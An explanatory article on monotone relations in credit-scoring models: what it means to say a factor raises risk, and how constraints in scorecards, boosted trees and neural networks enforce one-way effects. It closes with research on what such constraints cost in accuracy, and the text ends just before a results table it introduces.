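# Monotone relations in credit-scoring models: when stating one describes the model and when it misleads

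## What it means to say that a factor raises credit risk

Credit scoring uses statistical models to estimate how likely a borrower is to fail to repay. Banks, card issuers and online lenders use these estimates to decide whom to lend to, how much and at what price. A scoring model takes in facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and past missed payments, and returns a number. Lenders and advice sites explain the number one factor at a time. They say that missed payments raise your risk, that a higher income lowers it, and that high utilisation, which means using a large share of your card limit, raises it.

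Each of these sentences gives its factor a single direction, and a relation with a single direction is called monotone. Such a sentence describes some scoring models exactly. In others, the direction holds for most applicants but reverses for some. Sometimes the sentence describes only a simpler model built to explain the real one, but a refused applicant reads the same words in every case.

### From application to decision

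The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of its manual for US bank examiners, describes the traditional way to build a scoring model (the text dates from March 2007). The modeller sorts a sample of past accounts into good and bad, where "bad" usually covers payments 90 days late or worse. The sample normally has at least 1,000 of each, plus about 750 rejected applicants, whose behaviour the modeller has to guess because nobody lent to them. The modeller then searches the files for characteristics that separate the good accounts from the bad. There may be hundreds of candidates, but only a much smaller group become the model's inputs, typically including past repayment, current debt and how long the person has used credit.

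A points scorecard, the classic form of credit-scoring model, is a table with one row for each input. Each range of values in a row earns a set number of points, and an applicant's score is the sum of the points from all the rows.

The total score only ranks borrowers. To turn it into a probability of default, the lender checks how often past borrowers with the same score defaulted, a step called calibration. The probability of default is the model's estimate of the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a set period. FICO scores, the ones most Americans know, come from the Fair Isaac Corporation's formulas and run in the opposite direction. They range from 300 to 850, and a higher score means lower risk. So a factor that raises the number indicates higher risk if the number is a probability of default, but lower risk if it is a FICO score.

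Finally, the lender chooses a cutoff between approval and refusal, which is a business decision and not part of the model. A stricter cutoff reduces losses but turns away more people who would have repaid. Some banks have a person review applicants near the cutoff. ECB Banking Supervision, which oversees the euro area's large banks, held workshops with 13 of them and reported that their AI credit models support human decisions, though decisions on small retail loans are sometimes automatic.

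### Scorecards, learned models and black boxes

In a points scorecard, the points for utilisation depend only on utilisation. If they get worse at every step up in utilisation, they get worse for every person the scorecard covers. Anyone with the table can then see this at a glance, and the sentence "high utilisation raises your risk" restates the utilisation row.

Machine-learning models, or learned models, do not use fixed rows. *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable*, a 2026 article in International Banker, gives a simple account of how one works. Software reduces twelve months of bank records to measurable quantities, such as average income, how much it fluctuates and how often the account is overdrawn. The model then compares the whole combination with the records of earlier borrowers whose repayments or defaults the lender knows.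 The article's main example is an applicant with a thin file, meaning a credit record with little history. This person has regular pay and pays the rent on time, but has never had a card or a bank loan.

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, identifies gradient boosting as the method that has changed the field most. It builds a long series of small decision trees, each a short run of yes-or-no questions, and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Such models usually rank borrowers better than older statistical methods do, but they can violate what Koklev calls basic economic intuition. For example, a question about utilisation may follow one about the age of the credit file, and a "yes" may then raise the estimated risk for borrowers with long records but lower it for those with short records. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input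 depends on the value of another. De Haro Rodríguez and Alonso note in *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making* that, without constraints, a boosted model's estimated probability of default may also not fall steadily as income rises.

Lenders already use models of this kind. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that banks in the same 13-bank workshops mainly use decision-tree models for credit scoring. Affirm, an American lender that offers instalment loans at shop checkouts, has gone further with a new model that has no row to read. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and it learns from the order and timing of events in a credit history, according to PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can't See* (2026).

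A model is a black box when a person cannot read its behaviour from its form. One cause is complexity. A few of the 13 banks seemed to lack full insight into how some of their own models reach results, though Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample. The other cause is secrecy, which can make even a simple model a black box. The details of credit-bureau scores, for example, are mostly confidential, according to the FDIC manual.

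A lender that wants to say something definite about a factor can use a monotonicity constraint, which forces the direction of the factor's effect on predicted risk while the model is being fitted. Or it can leave the model alone and use a separate method afterwards to produce a post-hoc explanation of what the model does. A common method is to fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the outputs of the one that makes the decisions. Fitting the surrogate doesn't require data on who repaid.

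### What a monotone relation is

Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, give the standard definition. Write f(u, z) for the model's estimate, where u is the input in question and z stands for all the other inputs together. The estimate is monotone increasing in u if

f(u, z) ≤ f(u′, z) whenever u ≤ u′, for every possible z.

A relation is monotone increasing if, for every applicant, the output never falls when one input rises and all the others stay fixed. It is monotone decreasing if the output never rises under the same conditions. In credit, for example, the probability of default should rise with the number of past-due payments.

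"For every applicant" allows no exceptions. If the output falls as u rises for even one combination of the other inputs, the relation is not monotone, however many applicants behave as expected. For a smooth model, Chen and Ye's condition is that the slope of the output with respect to u is zero or more at every possible point, so a positive average slope is not enough. The other inputs, z, range over every combination the model could receive, including those of next year's applicants as well as those in the lender's records.

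The words "all the others stay fixed" mean that the comparison is between an applicant and an imaginary copy of the same applicant with one number changed, not between two people. A monotone model can give a lower probability of default to someone using 80% of their limit than to someone using 20%, if the rest of the first person's file is better.

And the definition says "never falls", which is weaker than "rises". A model that ignores utilisation altogether is monotone in utilisation.

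### Five claims in one sentence

Using a high percentage of your available credit "can have a negative impact on your FICO Scores", according to *What is Amounts Owed?* on myFICO, Fair Isaac's consumer site. The blunter statement that high utilisation raises your risk could mean any of the following.

- (a) In the data, defaults are commoner among people with high utilisation.
- (b) The model's output never falls when utilisation alone rises, for any applicant.
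- (c) The model's output rises on average when utilisation alone rises.
- (d) A simplified copy of the model has a positive coefficient on utilisation.
- (e) Using more of the limit causes people to default.

Claim (a) is about borrowers, and the evidence for something very close to it is strong. *Delinquency Is Increasingly in the Cards for Maxed‑Out Borrowers* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tracked card balances held by people who were up to date on all their cards. Over a year, about 1% of balances became delinquent among borrowers who had been using less than 20% of their limit, compared with about a third among those using 90% or more. These are missed payments and not yet defaults, and the percentages count dollars of debt, not people, but the gap is large enough to leave little doubt about the pattern.

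This does not establish claim (e), that heavy use causes the trouble. Utilisation is a balance divided by a limit, and lenders set the limit. The same economists found a median total limit of $5,000 among borrowers with utilisation of 90% or more, against $21,000 among those under 20%, and they note that people with higher incomes and better scores typically get higher limits. So utilisation partly reflects earlier lenders' judgments of the borrower. A lender can also raise someone's utilisation by cutting the limit, even if the borrower spends nothing more. Recorded utilisation can be higher than actual utilisation, too. According to the FDIC manual, if a bank does not report a card's limit, the scoring model may substitute the highest balance ever drawn.

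Claim (a) does not imply claim (b) either. The raw pattern comes from comparing people who also differ in income, limits and repayment history. In a model that also uses these inputs, utilisation may add little, or higher utilisation may predict lower risk for some small group whose defaults barely affect the overall figures.

The reverse inference fails too, because claim (b) is only about the model, and a lender can make it true by imposing a rule. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes its rule as "a normative commitment rather than an empirical hypothesis" and excludes from the score any part that lacks a proof of monotonicity. This is a respectable policy, but it means that the model's one-way behaviour is no evidence about how borrowers behave, because the model would have behaved that way whatever the records contained.

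Claim (b) nearly implies claim (c), because if no applicant's output ever falls as the factor rises, the average cannot fall either, though it could stay flat. Claim (c) does not imply claim (b), since a rise for many applicants can outweigh a fall for a few. Claim (c) is usually illustrated with a partial dependence curve, which plots the model's average output over many applicants as one input varies. Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, warns that such a curve can mislead where inputs interact.

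Claim (d) describes a separate model, a copy of the one that made the decision. If the copy is a plain linear formula, it has one coefficient per input, the same for everybody, so each input has a single direction even when it has two in the original. Hall says there are few theoretical guarantees that a small decision tree, a common type of surrogate, truly represents the original, and advises always measuring the error.

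Even if claim (e) is true, we can't infer anything about a model from it. Running up a card would still be a bad idea for many people even if a lender left utilisation out of its model.

Fair Isaac's myFICO says that, in some cases, low utilisation does more for a score than using none of the available credit. Its article *Is 0 Greater Than 1 When it Comes to Utilization?*, aimed particularly at people who are new to credit or rebuilding it, explains that the score is meant to measure responsible use of credit, and a reported balance of zero gives no evidence of that. The article suggests paying the card on the billing date, so that a small balance appears on the record first. This looks like a failure of claim (b) at the very bottom of the utilisation scale, in a score that millions of people have. But going from no balance to a small one also changes other inputs to the score, such as how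 many accounts have balances, so the "all others fixed" condition may not hold.

### An invented lender

A made-up case is easier to pin down. All the figures that follow are invented.

A lender's model uses two inputs, utilisation (u) and whether the applicant has an ordinary or a thin file. Utilisation is spread evenly from 0 to 1 among applicants, independently of file type. For the 90% of applicants with ordinary files, the model estimates the probability of default as 4 + 10u percent. For the 10% with thin files, it estimates 20 − 5u percent. The lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above the 15% cutoff.

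For an ordinary file, the estimated risk rises from 4% with an unused card to 14% with one at its limit. For a thin file, it starts at 20%, because the lender knows so little, and falls to 15% as card use increases. This downward slope is an assumption, but a plausible one, since regular card use may be the only sign of activity for someone with almost no credit record.

Ana has a thin file and is using 90% of her limit, so u = 0.9. Her estimate is 20 − 5 × 0.9 = 15.5%, and the lender refuses her.

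If Ana still had a thin file but her utilisation were u = 0.2, her estimate would be 19%, higher than the 15.5% she has at u = 0.9. The output falls as utilisation alone rises, so claim (b) is false for this model.

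## Building a one-way relation into the model

The invented lender's model is not monotone in utilisation because of one term, the interaction between utilisation and file type. With t = 1 for a thin file and t = 0 for an ordinary one, the model's two formulas combine into one: the estimated probability of default, in percent, is 4 + 10u + 16t − 15ut. Without the interaction term, −15ut, the slope on utilisation would be 10 for everybody. If the term's coefficient were −10, the thin-file line would be flat and the model would be monotone, since a flat line never falls. A monotone model can therefore contain interactions, as long as none is strong enough to reverse the direction of a slope. The simplest way to ensure this is to leave interactions out.

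### Coefficients and bins

Logistic regression, for decades the standard formula in credit scoring, gives each input one weight, adds everything up and converts the sum into a probability:

s = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The probability always rises with s, and s changes by b₁ for each extra unit of x₁, whatever the other inputs are. If x₁ is utilisation and b₁ is positive, the model's estimate rises with utilisation for every applicant, and anyone can see this from the sign of b₁ alone.

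The formula guarantees a single direction, though not necessarily the one the lender expected. Utilisation and total card balance tend to rise together. When a model contains both, the balance coefficient may capture most of the effect, leaving utilisation with a small negative coefficient. The model is then still monotone in utilisation, but in the wrong direction. Modellers usually drop the input with the wrong sign or refit with its sign constrained. Adding a squared term, or a product such as the invented lender's ut, removes the guarantee of a single direction.

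A scorecard gives each range of an input's values its own points, so the input's effect need not be linear, but the ranges can come out in the wrong order. Suppose four utilisation ranges hold equal numbers of past borrowers, and their default rates (also invented) are 5%, 9%, 7% and 12%. The drop from 9% to 7% goes against the overall trend, perhaps only because of chance. Modellers merge neighbouring ranges until the rates run in one direction.

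The pool-adjacent-violators method does this merging systematically. The modeller goes through the ranges from left to right and, wherever a rate is lower than the one before it, gives both ranges their average. With rates of 5, 9, 7 and 12, the 7 is lower than the 9, so both become 8. The modeller then has to check that the merged rate hasn't dropped below the one to its left. Here 8 is above 5, and 12 is above 8, so the final rates are 5, 8, 8 and 12.

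When ranges hold different numbers of borrowers, the average is weighted, so 300 borrowers at 9% and 100 at 7% pool to 8.5%. Merging two ranges can also put their new rate out of order with an earlier range, which must then be merged too. For example, in four ranges of equal size, rates of 6%, 9%, 1% and 12% first become 6%, 5%, 5% and 12%. Because 6% is still above 5%, the first three ranges all merge at about 5.3%.

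The answer this produces is optimal in a definite sense. If rᵢ is the observed rate in range i and nᵢ the number of borrowers in it, the method finds the values mᵢ that minimise

Σ nᵢ(rᵢ − mᵢ)², subject to m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ m₃ ≤ …

Isotonic regression fits a curve whose only constraint is that it never falls. In the example, moving both 9 and 7 to 8 gives a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 for each pair of borrowers, one from each range, while keeping the 9 and raising the 7 to 9 gives 4. Lenders can also use this method for calibration, since it keeps applicants in the same order apart from some new ties.

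Merging ranges puts the raw default rates in order, but the points must also be in order. In a common design, the modeller replaces each range with the log-odds of its merged default rate and fits one coefficient for the whole row. If that coefficient is positive, the points keep the order of the rates. If the modeller instead fits a separate coefficient for every range, the other inputs can put the points out of order, so somebody has to check the finished table.

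### Boosted trees

Boosted trees produce interactions automatically, so the modeller has to restrict the fitting to guarantee a one-way relation. *Monotonic Constraints*, a page in the documentation of the widely used boosting library XGBoost, uses the standard definition of a monotone relation. The user passes a list with one value per input: 1 if the output may never fall as the input rises, −1 if it may never rise, and 0 for no constraint.

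A tree grows by trying many splits and keeping the one that improves the fit most. Each split divides applicants into two groups and gives each group its own value. With an increasing constraint on utilisation, XGBoost rejects any split that would give the low-utilisation group a higher value than the high-utilisation group, however much the split would improve the fit.

Suppose the invented lender refits its model as a tree, on borrowers who default at exactly the rates its formulas give. Among thin files, any cut on utilisation puts the riskier group on the left. A cut at 50%, for example, gives default rates of 18.75% on the left and 16.25% on the right. The procedure rejects every such split, so every thin-file applicant gets the same estimate, the group's average of 17.5%.

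Passing that test at every split does not guarantee a monotone tree. Suppose the tree splits on utilisation at 50% and then splits each side by file type. Across all borrowers, default rates average about 7.7% below the cut and 12.0% above it, which is the right order, so the first split passes. The file-type splits also pass because file type has no constraint. But thin-file borrowers have a default rate of 18.75% on the low side and 16.25% on the high side, so a thin-file applicant's estimate falls when their utilisation rises past 50%.

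XGBoost uses bounds to stop later splits from reversing the relation. When it accepts a split on a constrained input, it takes the midpoint between the values of the two sides, which is 9.85% in this example. Later splits on the left cannot produce values above that midpoint, and later splits on the right cannot produce values below it. If an applicant's utilisation rises past 50% and nothing else changes, the applicant moves from a group at or below 9.85% to one at or above it, so the estimate cannot fall.

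| Invented group | Actual default rate | Tree with the midpoint bound | Closest monotone fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file, utilisation under 50% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Ordinary file, utilisation 50% or more | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Thin file, utilisation under 50% | 18.75% | 9.85% | 17.5% |
| Thin file, utilisation 50% or more | 16.25% | 16.25% | 17.5% |

The bound enforces the constraint but is stricter than monotonicity requires. It lowers the estimate for thin-file applicants with low utilisation to 9.85%, about half their true rate, although an estimate of 17.5% for both thin-file groups would also have satisfied the constraint. Later trees in the series can correct much of this error, for instance by raising the estimate for all thin files at once.

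*Parameters*, the settings page for the rival library LightGBM, describes three methods for enforcing a monotone constraint. The default, basic, does not slow training at all but "over-constrains the predictions". The other two, intermediate and advanced, compare groups more precisely, so they are less restrictive and should predict significantly better, but they may take longer to fit. LightGBM also has a penalty setting that can forbid splits on constrained inputs in the top levels of a tree, where a bound affects everything below. With that setting at 1, the invented lender's tree would have to split on file type first and would produce the values in the last column of the table.

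Constraints can also stop a tree from growing. XGBoost's faster fitting methods look at only a limited number of possible cut points, and the constraint may rule out every one of them. The tree then ends up shallower than it needs to be, and the documentation suggests offering more cut points. Version 3.4.0 takes a gentler approach for trees whose leaves hold several outputs at once. If the two sides would come out in the wrong order for one of the outputs, XGBoost gives both sides a common value. Leaving aside one optional penalty, that value is

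−(G_left + G_right) / (H_left + H_right + 2λ),

where G adds up how far the current predictions miss on each side, H measures roughly how much evidence each side holds, and λ is a damping constant. XGBoost then moves the result inside any bounds inherited from higher up. This is the pooling step of isotonic regression again, carried out inside a tree.

According to Koklev, CatBoost builds symmetric trees, which use the same split at every node on a level, and after each round it shrinks the existing model in a way that preserves monotonicity overall. XGBoost and LightGBM instead rely mainly on the local split tests and the bounds.

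### Neural networks

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the total through a fixed curve called an activation. If every weight is zero or positive and the activation never falls as the total rises, then raising an input never lowers the output of any unit in the first layer. The same holds for each later layer, so raising an input never lowers the network's output. The constants can take any value. To keep the weights positive during training, a modeller can let the software adjust an unrestricted number θ and use log(1 + e^θ) as the weight, which is positive for any θ.

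Some inputs should lower the output, and a modeller can handle those by reversing their scale. FICO's blog post *Trusted AI* describes a more flexible method, which gives every node a polarity of +1, −1 or 0. A connection between two nodes of the same polarity must have a positive weight, and one between opposite polarities must have a negative weight. In FICO's example, the share of a balance that the borrower has paid off has a weight of −2.2 into a hidden unit, and that unit has a weight of −1.7 into the credit score. The two negatives cancel, so paying off a larger share raises the score. The software re-estimates the polarities of the hidden units after every round of training, so the model can still learn useful intermediate factors as long as all the routes from one input to the output agree in sign.

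Positive weights can restrict a network more than the lender intended. The most common activation, the ReLU, is zero up to a point and then a straight upward line. As Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, explains, adding up such curves with positive weights only ever gives curves that get steeper. A network built this way cannot represent an effect that levels off, whatever its size. That is a serious defect in credit, where the first missed payment usually says more about a borrower than the fifth. S-shaped activations such as tanh remove the restriction and keep the guarantee. In one of Tan's experiments, changing only the activation raised a simple monotone model's AUC by up to 0.0096. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

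Another design, the neural additive model, gives up interactions between inputs so that people can read it. Each input has its own small network, which produces one curve, and the model adds the curves and converts the sum to a probability. It works like a scorecard with smooth curves in place of rows of points. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, make the curves monotone with a penalty. They lay a grid of points along each constrained input, measure the curve's slope at every point, and add up the squares of any slopes that run the wrong way. They first train with no weight on this penalty, and if violations remain, they increase the weight and retrain until there are none.

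Checking a grid is practical because each curve has only one input. In an ordinary network, the slope with respect to utilisation depends on all the other inputs, so the grid would have to cover every combination of them. On two public credit datasets, the constrained additive models matched the AUC of the unconstrained networks. However, the constraint allows flat curves, and the models did not always learn sensible ones. For a set of Taiwanese card accounts, the curve for the latest month's repayment status rose until a payment was two months late and then stayed almost flat, which the authors call "undoubtedly incorrect".

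### Why this is a proof

The guarantee for all of these methods except the last holds because two steps that never reverse the order of their inputs also never reverse it when applied in sequence. In symbols, if x ≤ x′ always gives g(x) ≤ g(x′), and s ≤ s′ always gives F(s) ≤ F(s′), then x ≤ x′ always gives F(g(x)) ≤ F(g(x′)). In a boosted model, the bounds make each tree monotone, a sum of monotone trees is monotone, and the conversion to a probability is increasing.

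This argument doesn't depend on data, so it covers every possible applicant and still holds after the lender retrains the model. If a test on a finished model finds no violation, one may still exist. The grid penalty falls between a proof and a test, since a curve could in principle dip between two grid points. Chen and Ye consider the check exact enough if the curves are smooth.

Credit histories unfold over time, and Tan's paper carries the argument through a sequence of months. The model reads a borrower's exposure month by month, where exposure means a quantity such as utilisation for which more should mean riskier. It keeps only two numbers in memory:

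eₜ = α·eₜ₋₁ + g₁(xₜ), with α between 0 and 1

mₜ = max(mₜ₋₁, g₂(xₜ))

Here e is a running total in which older months count for less, which Tan describes as a decaying average, and m is the worst month so far. The curves g₁ and g₂ never fall, and neither does the function F that turns the final e and m into a score. The proof goes one month at a time. If e was at least as high last month, and this month's exposure is at least as high, then e is at least as high now, because α is positive and g₁ never falls. The same goes for m, because the larger of two numbers cannot drop when either rises.

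As an invented example, let α be 0.5 and let both curves leave exposure unchanged. Utilisation of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4 over three months gives e = 0.2, then 0.9, then 0.85, and the maximum utilisation is 0.8. If utilisation in the first month had been 0.6 instead, e would end at 0.95 and the maximum would still be 0.8. The extra 0.4 of borrowing in the first month adds only 0.1 to e by the third month, but it lowers neither e nor the maximum.

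Some natural designs break the one-way relation. A modeller might want the memory to fade faster when recent exposure is high, on the theory that recent months are then informative enough. Suppose a borrower has built up a total of 10 from earlier months. If exposure this month is 0.2 and the model keeps 90% of the past, the new total is 9.2. If exposure is 0.8 and the model therefore keeps only 50%, the total is 5.8, so borrowing more makes the borrower look safer. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, Tan's companion paper on real data, excludes attention for a related reason. Attention, the mechanism inside transformers such as Affirm's new underwriting model, divides a fixed amount of weight among the parts of a history, so a higher value in one month can draw weight away from a worse month. A transformer may still behave monotonically in practice, but its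 structure doesn't guarantee it.

### What Tan measured

To check the construction, Tan generated artificial 24-month exposure histories in which true risk always rises with exposure. Tan then compared pairs of histories, one at least as high as the other in every month, and counted how often a model gave the higher one a lower score. Some pairs were random, and others came from a search for the worst case. The monotone model had no violations in 128,724 pairs. Unconstrained networks violated the order in 38.5% to 40.4% of them, even though true risk never fell as exposure rose in their training data.

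The networks trained with a penalty on violations did little better, at 34.5% to 35.6%. Tan kept the penalty's weight fixed, whereas Chen and Ye raised theirs until the violations on the grid disappeared, so this is evidence against fixed-weight penalties more than against penalties in general. Tan also chose two risk patterns that he expected to cause violations. On random pairs alone, the violation rates of the unconstrained models were 8.6% to 13.7% for one pattern and 31.9% to 40.5% for the other.

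Guaranteeing the one-way relation caused almost no loss of accuracy. In comparisons with two unconstrained recurrent networks on five artificial risk patterns, the confidence intervals allowed for an AUC loss of at most 0.0017. However, the artificial data obeyed the constraint exactly, and their risk patterns came from the same family of formulas as the model, so a large loss was very unlikely. The test shows that the method works, but it provides little evidence about borrowers whose behaviour does not fit the constraint.

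Tan mainly argues that comparing a constrained model with an unconstrained one is the wrong test, because lenders already use monotone pipelines. They reduce histories to averages over recent months, maximums and counts of bad months, and feed these to constrained boosted trees. Each summary is monotone and so are the trees, so their composition is too. The open question is whether learning the summaries from data works better than choosing them by hand.

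Building in a one-way relation often makes little difference. A single learned memory reproduced decaying averages, running totals and counts of bad months almost perfectly, with rank correlations above 0.996. It did worse on the longest run of bad months (0.924), the lowest exposure in the history (0.829) and an average confined to the early months (0.628). Explicitly adding the missing summary to the model, in a provably monotone form, fixed each failure.

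In the companion paper's tests on real loans, the value of learned summaries depended on how tightly the lender constrained the other inputs. On records of 458,913 American Express customers, three learned features raised accuracy on the dataset's official measure by 0.0043 to 0.0051 when every other input was a constrained summary. They added nothing significant when the model could use all 188 available columns without constraints. But the unconstrained model's score moved against the expected direction on 9.1% to 15.2% of increases in an input, while the constrained models' scores never did.

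Tan trained models on mortgages made up to 2005 and tested them on mortgages from 2007 to 2009. Adding national unemployment and house prices as ordinary inputs made predictions slightly worse. When the same two series instead controlled how quickly the model's memory faded and how heavily each month's exposure counted, AUC on Fannie Mae loans rose by 0.015 to 0.021. A repeat on Freddie Mac loans, with the design fixed in advance, gave gains of 0.006 to 0.013. The proof still holds because a borrower's balance does not move the unemployment rate, so the economy can affect the model in any way without changing the order of two exposure histories.

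### When each input is monotone and waiting still pays

All the guarantees so far concern a change in one input while the rest stay fixed, but a borrower's inputs often change two at a time. When a payment that is 45 days late goes unpaid for another month, it moves from the count of payments 30 to 59 days late to the count of those 60 to 89 days late. One input falls and another rises, so monotonicity in each does not determine which way the estimate moves.

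Chen and Ye, in their 2023 paper, call the missing condition pairwise monotonicity. Let a count the graver events and b the milder ones, and let z stand for everything else. Then adding c graver events must raise the estimate at least as much as adding c milder ones:

f(a, b + c, z) ≤ f(a + c, b, z)

The strong form requires this for all values of a and b. It suits late payments, where a longer delay should always count at least as much as a shorter one. The weak form requires it only where a and b start out equal, and suits events that differ in age but not in severity. One recent credit application is clearly a worse sign than one old one, but it is less clear whether five recent applications are worse than two recent and three old ones.

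To see whether the gap matters, Chen and Ye fitted a monotone additive model to *Give Me Some Credit*, a public dataset of American borrowers. It had to satisfy monotonicity in each input and the weak pairwise condition. The model assigned these amounts to late payments, on the log-odds scale, where more means riskier:

| Days late | No payments | One payment | Two payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 59 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
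| 60 to 89 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 90 or more | 0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

The model can rate a borrower as safer for letting a debt age, even though every row of the table rises from left to right and, for any given number of payments, a longer delay adds more to the total. Suppose someone with one payment in the 60-to-89-day row and one in the 90-day row misses another. Once that payment is 30 days late, the total is 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.7 = 3.9. If it goes unpaid for another month, it moves to the 60-to-89-day row, and the total falls to 1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4.

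This happens because the rows level off. A second payment in the 60-to-89-day row adds only 0.3, while the first one in the 30-to-59-day row adds 0.8, so moving a payment from the 30-to-59-day row to the 60-to-89-day row lowers the total by 0.5. An additive model could avoid the problem if its curves kept rising, for example as straight lines that are steeper for longer delays, but in these data each further late payment adds less than the one before. Chen and Ye prove that if an additive model's curve for the more serious event is flat anywhere, the strong condition forces the curve for the milder event to be flat everywhere. The model would then ignore short delays.

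They let one small network handle the three counts together and keep separate curves for the other inputs. The refitted model loses no AUC, and it scores the borrower 3.1 after the new missed payment and 3.2 if that payment goes unpaid for another month. The lender now has to read a block of 27 combinations instead of three rows. The method enforces the conditions with penalties on a grid, and they acknowledge that it did not yet certify all three types of monotonicity.

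Changing the inputs would achieve the same thing more simply. Suppose the lender counts payments that were *at least* 30, at least 60 and at least 90 days late. The borrower starts with counts of 2, 2 and 1. The new missed payment makes them 3, 2 and 1, and letting it age makes them 3, 3 and 1. No count goes down as a debt gets older, so an ordinary monotone constraint on each of the three prevents the model from improving a borrower's score because a debt has aged. This also works in XGBoost or LightGBM, where the modeler can set a direction for each input but can't specify a comparison between two inputs.

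Data alone may never expose the problem. Chen and Ye construct a case in which an additive model fits every recorded borrower exactly and is wrong only for a combination of feature values that no recorded borrower has. If borrowers learned that this combination scored badly and avoided it, the records would still contain no examples of it.

### Where the guarantee stops

A proof of monotonicity covers only the inputs the lender constrained, in the direction the lender chose. XGBoost leaves an input unconstrained if the user does not name it, and FICO's networks do the same for an input with polarity 0. Koklev deliberately left inputs unconstrained where the evidence on their direction was mixed. That seems wise, but a lender that does so can no longer make a general statement about the direction of those inputs.

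The proof also doesn't show that the chosen direction is right. In the American Express study, Tan set the direction of 15 inputs from the development data, but had to reverse two of those directions for one sample of customers and four for a sample of customers under heavy strain. The resulting models are all provably monotone, yet some inputs raise the score in one model and lower it in another.

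The machine-learning platform H2O allows constraints only on numerical columns, according to its documentation page *monotone_constraints*. Coding categories as numbers gets around this restriction, but it doesn't give them a meaningful order. The Taiwanese data in Chen and Ye's 2022 paper record each month's repayment status as −2 for no spending, −1 for a balance paid in full, 0 for a balance carried over, and 1 to 9 for months of delay. Chen and Ye were unsure how to rank the first three and set them aside. An increasing constraint on the whole column would force the model to treat an unused card as no riskier than one paid in full, but among the invented lender's thin-file customers, the unused card is riskier.

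Missing values have no place on the scale either. Koklev let each library handle blanks its own way, and XGBoost, for example, learns from the data which side of a split to send them to. An applicant whose utilisation is blank may therefore get a lower estimate than the same applicant with any recorded utilisation. If a lender stores blanks as −1 or 999, the constraint treats them as the lowest or highest utilisation. Tan's recurrent model decays its memory over a missing month and adds nothing for it. This preserves the order among recorded months, but a borrower looks no worse, and often better, if a bad month goes unreported.

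A model can be monotone in an input without being monotone in the behaviour behind it. For example, a model might include the rise in card utilisation over the past six months, with a constraint that a bigger rise never lowers the estimated risk. Someone who went from 20% to 60% has a rise of 40 points. Had the same person been at 50% six months ago, the rise would be 10 points and the estimated risk could be lower, although the person would have owed more in the past and the same today. Tan's stricter rule therefore excludes all trends and changes in balances, even though this discards useful information.

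Tan also excludes months since the last delinquency, though the case for excluding it is weaker. A new late payment can only shorten that period, so the direction still holds, as long as the lender records people who have never been late as having the longest period. If it records them as zero, a first late payment can look like an improvement a few months later.

Even Tan's pipeline contains an exception. For each input in the American Express study, a first-stage model combined the last, average, lowest and highest values with a measure of volatility. Tan left the volatility measure unconstrained because it predicts default but has no consistent direction. The later stages were fully constrained, but the pipeline as a whole is not provably monotone, since a later model cannot correct a reversal that an earlier one introduced. Removing the exception would have lowered the baseline's score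 on the accuracy measure by about 0.01, roughly twice what the learned features added.

The steps after the model matter as much. A single cutoff preserves the order, because an applicant whose estimate goes up can move only from approval to refusal. A calibration curve that never falls also preserves it, as does an average of several monotone models. Separate scorecards for different groups are riskier. If a lender uses one scorecard for people who carry a balance and another for people who do not, a small change in the balance can move an applicant from one scorecard to the other, and nothing ensures that the two totals are in the right order. A loan officer who overrides the decision is not bound by the model's constraint. A card issuer may also combine the risk estimate with a second model that predicts revenue. Customers who carry large balances pay more interest, so higher utilisation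 could improve an applicant's chance of approval even though the estimated probability of default never falls.

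## What the constraint costs and what happens when the data disagree

A monotonicity constraint rules out some of the shapes a model could otherwise take, so the best constrained model cannot fit the training records better than the best unconstrained one. It sometimes predicts better for new applicants, because some of the excluded shapes would only have fitted noise. A lender has to measure how much accuracy the constraint loses on borrowers the model has not seen, and then ask why the data showed the opposite trend.

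### The price of monotonicity

Koklev made this measurement with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost on five public datasets, four covering consumers and one covering Polish companies. The constrained and unconstrained models used the same borrowers and inputs. Koklev chose settings such as tree depth separately for each model by searching the same grid, usually of 625 combinations. Most tests used a random 30% of the records. For Lending Club, an American peer-to-peer lending platform, Koklev trained on loans issued from 2007 to 2015 and tested on loans from 2017 and 2018, which is closer to how a lender would use a model.

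Koklev defines the price of monotonicity as the relative loss in AUC:

price = (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints × 100%

If AUC falls from 0.780 to 0.772, the relative loss is about 1%. A negative loss means the constraints helped. Dividing by the full AUC makes losses look a little smaller than they are, since random guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. The same fall is nearly 3% of the 0.28 that the model gained over guessing.

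Koklev used a paired bootstrap to estimate how much of the difference in AUC between the two models might be due to chance. This meant drawing 1,000 random samples from the test borrowers, with replacement, and computing both models' AUCs on each. A sample full of easy cases raises both AUCs, so the difference varies much less than either AUC does. The middle 95% of the 1,000 differences forms an interval, and an interval that excludes zero suggests a real effect. The intervals don't reflect how results would vary with a different training sample, because the procedure never retrains the models and Koklev split each dataset only once.

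AUC measures only ranking. If a lender halved every estimated probability, the AUC would stay the same even though the estimates would be badly wrong. The Brier score would get worse. It is the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome, with 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, so lower is better. A borrower with an estimate of 20% adds 0.04 to the sum after repaying and 0.64 after defaulting.

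The table gives Koklev's losses, averaged over the three libraries. The last column comes from a separate test, run only with XGBoost, in which Koklev reversed every constraint.

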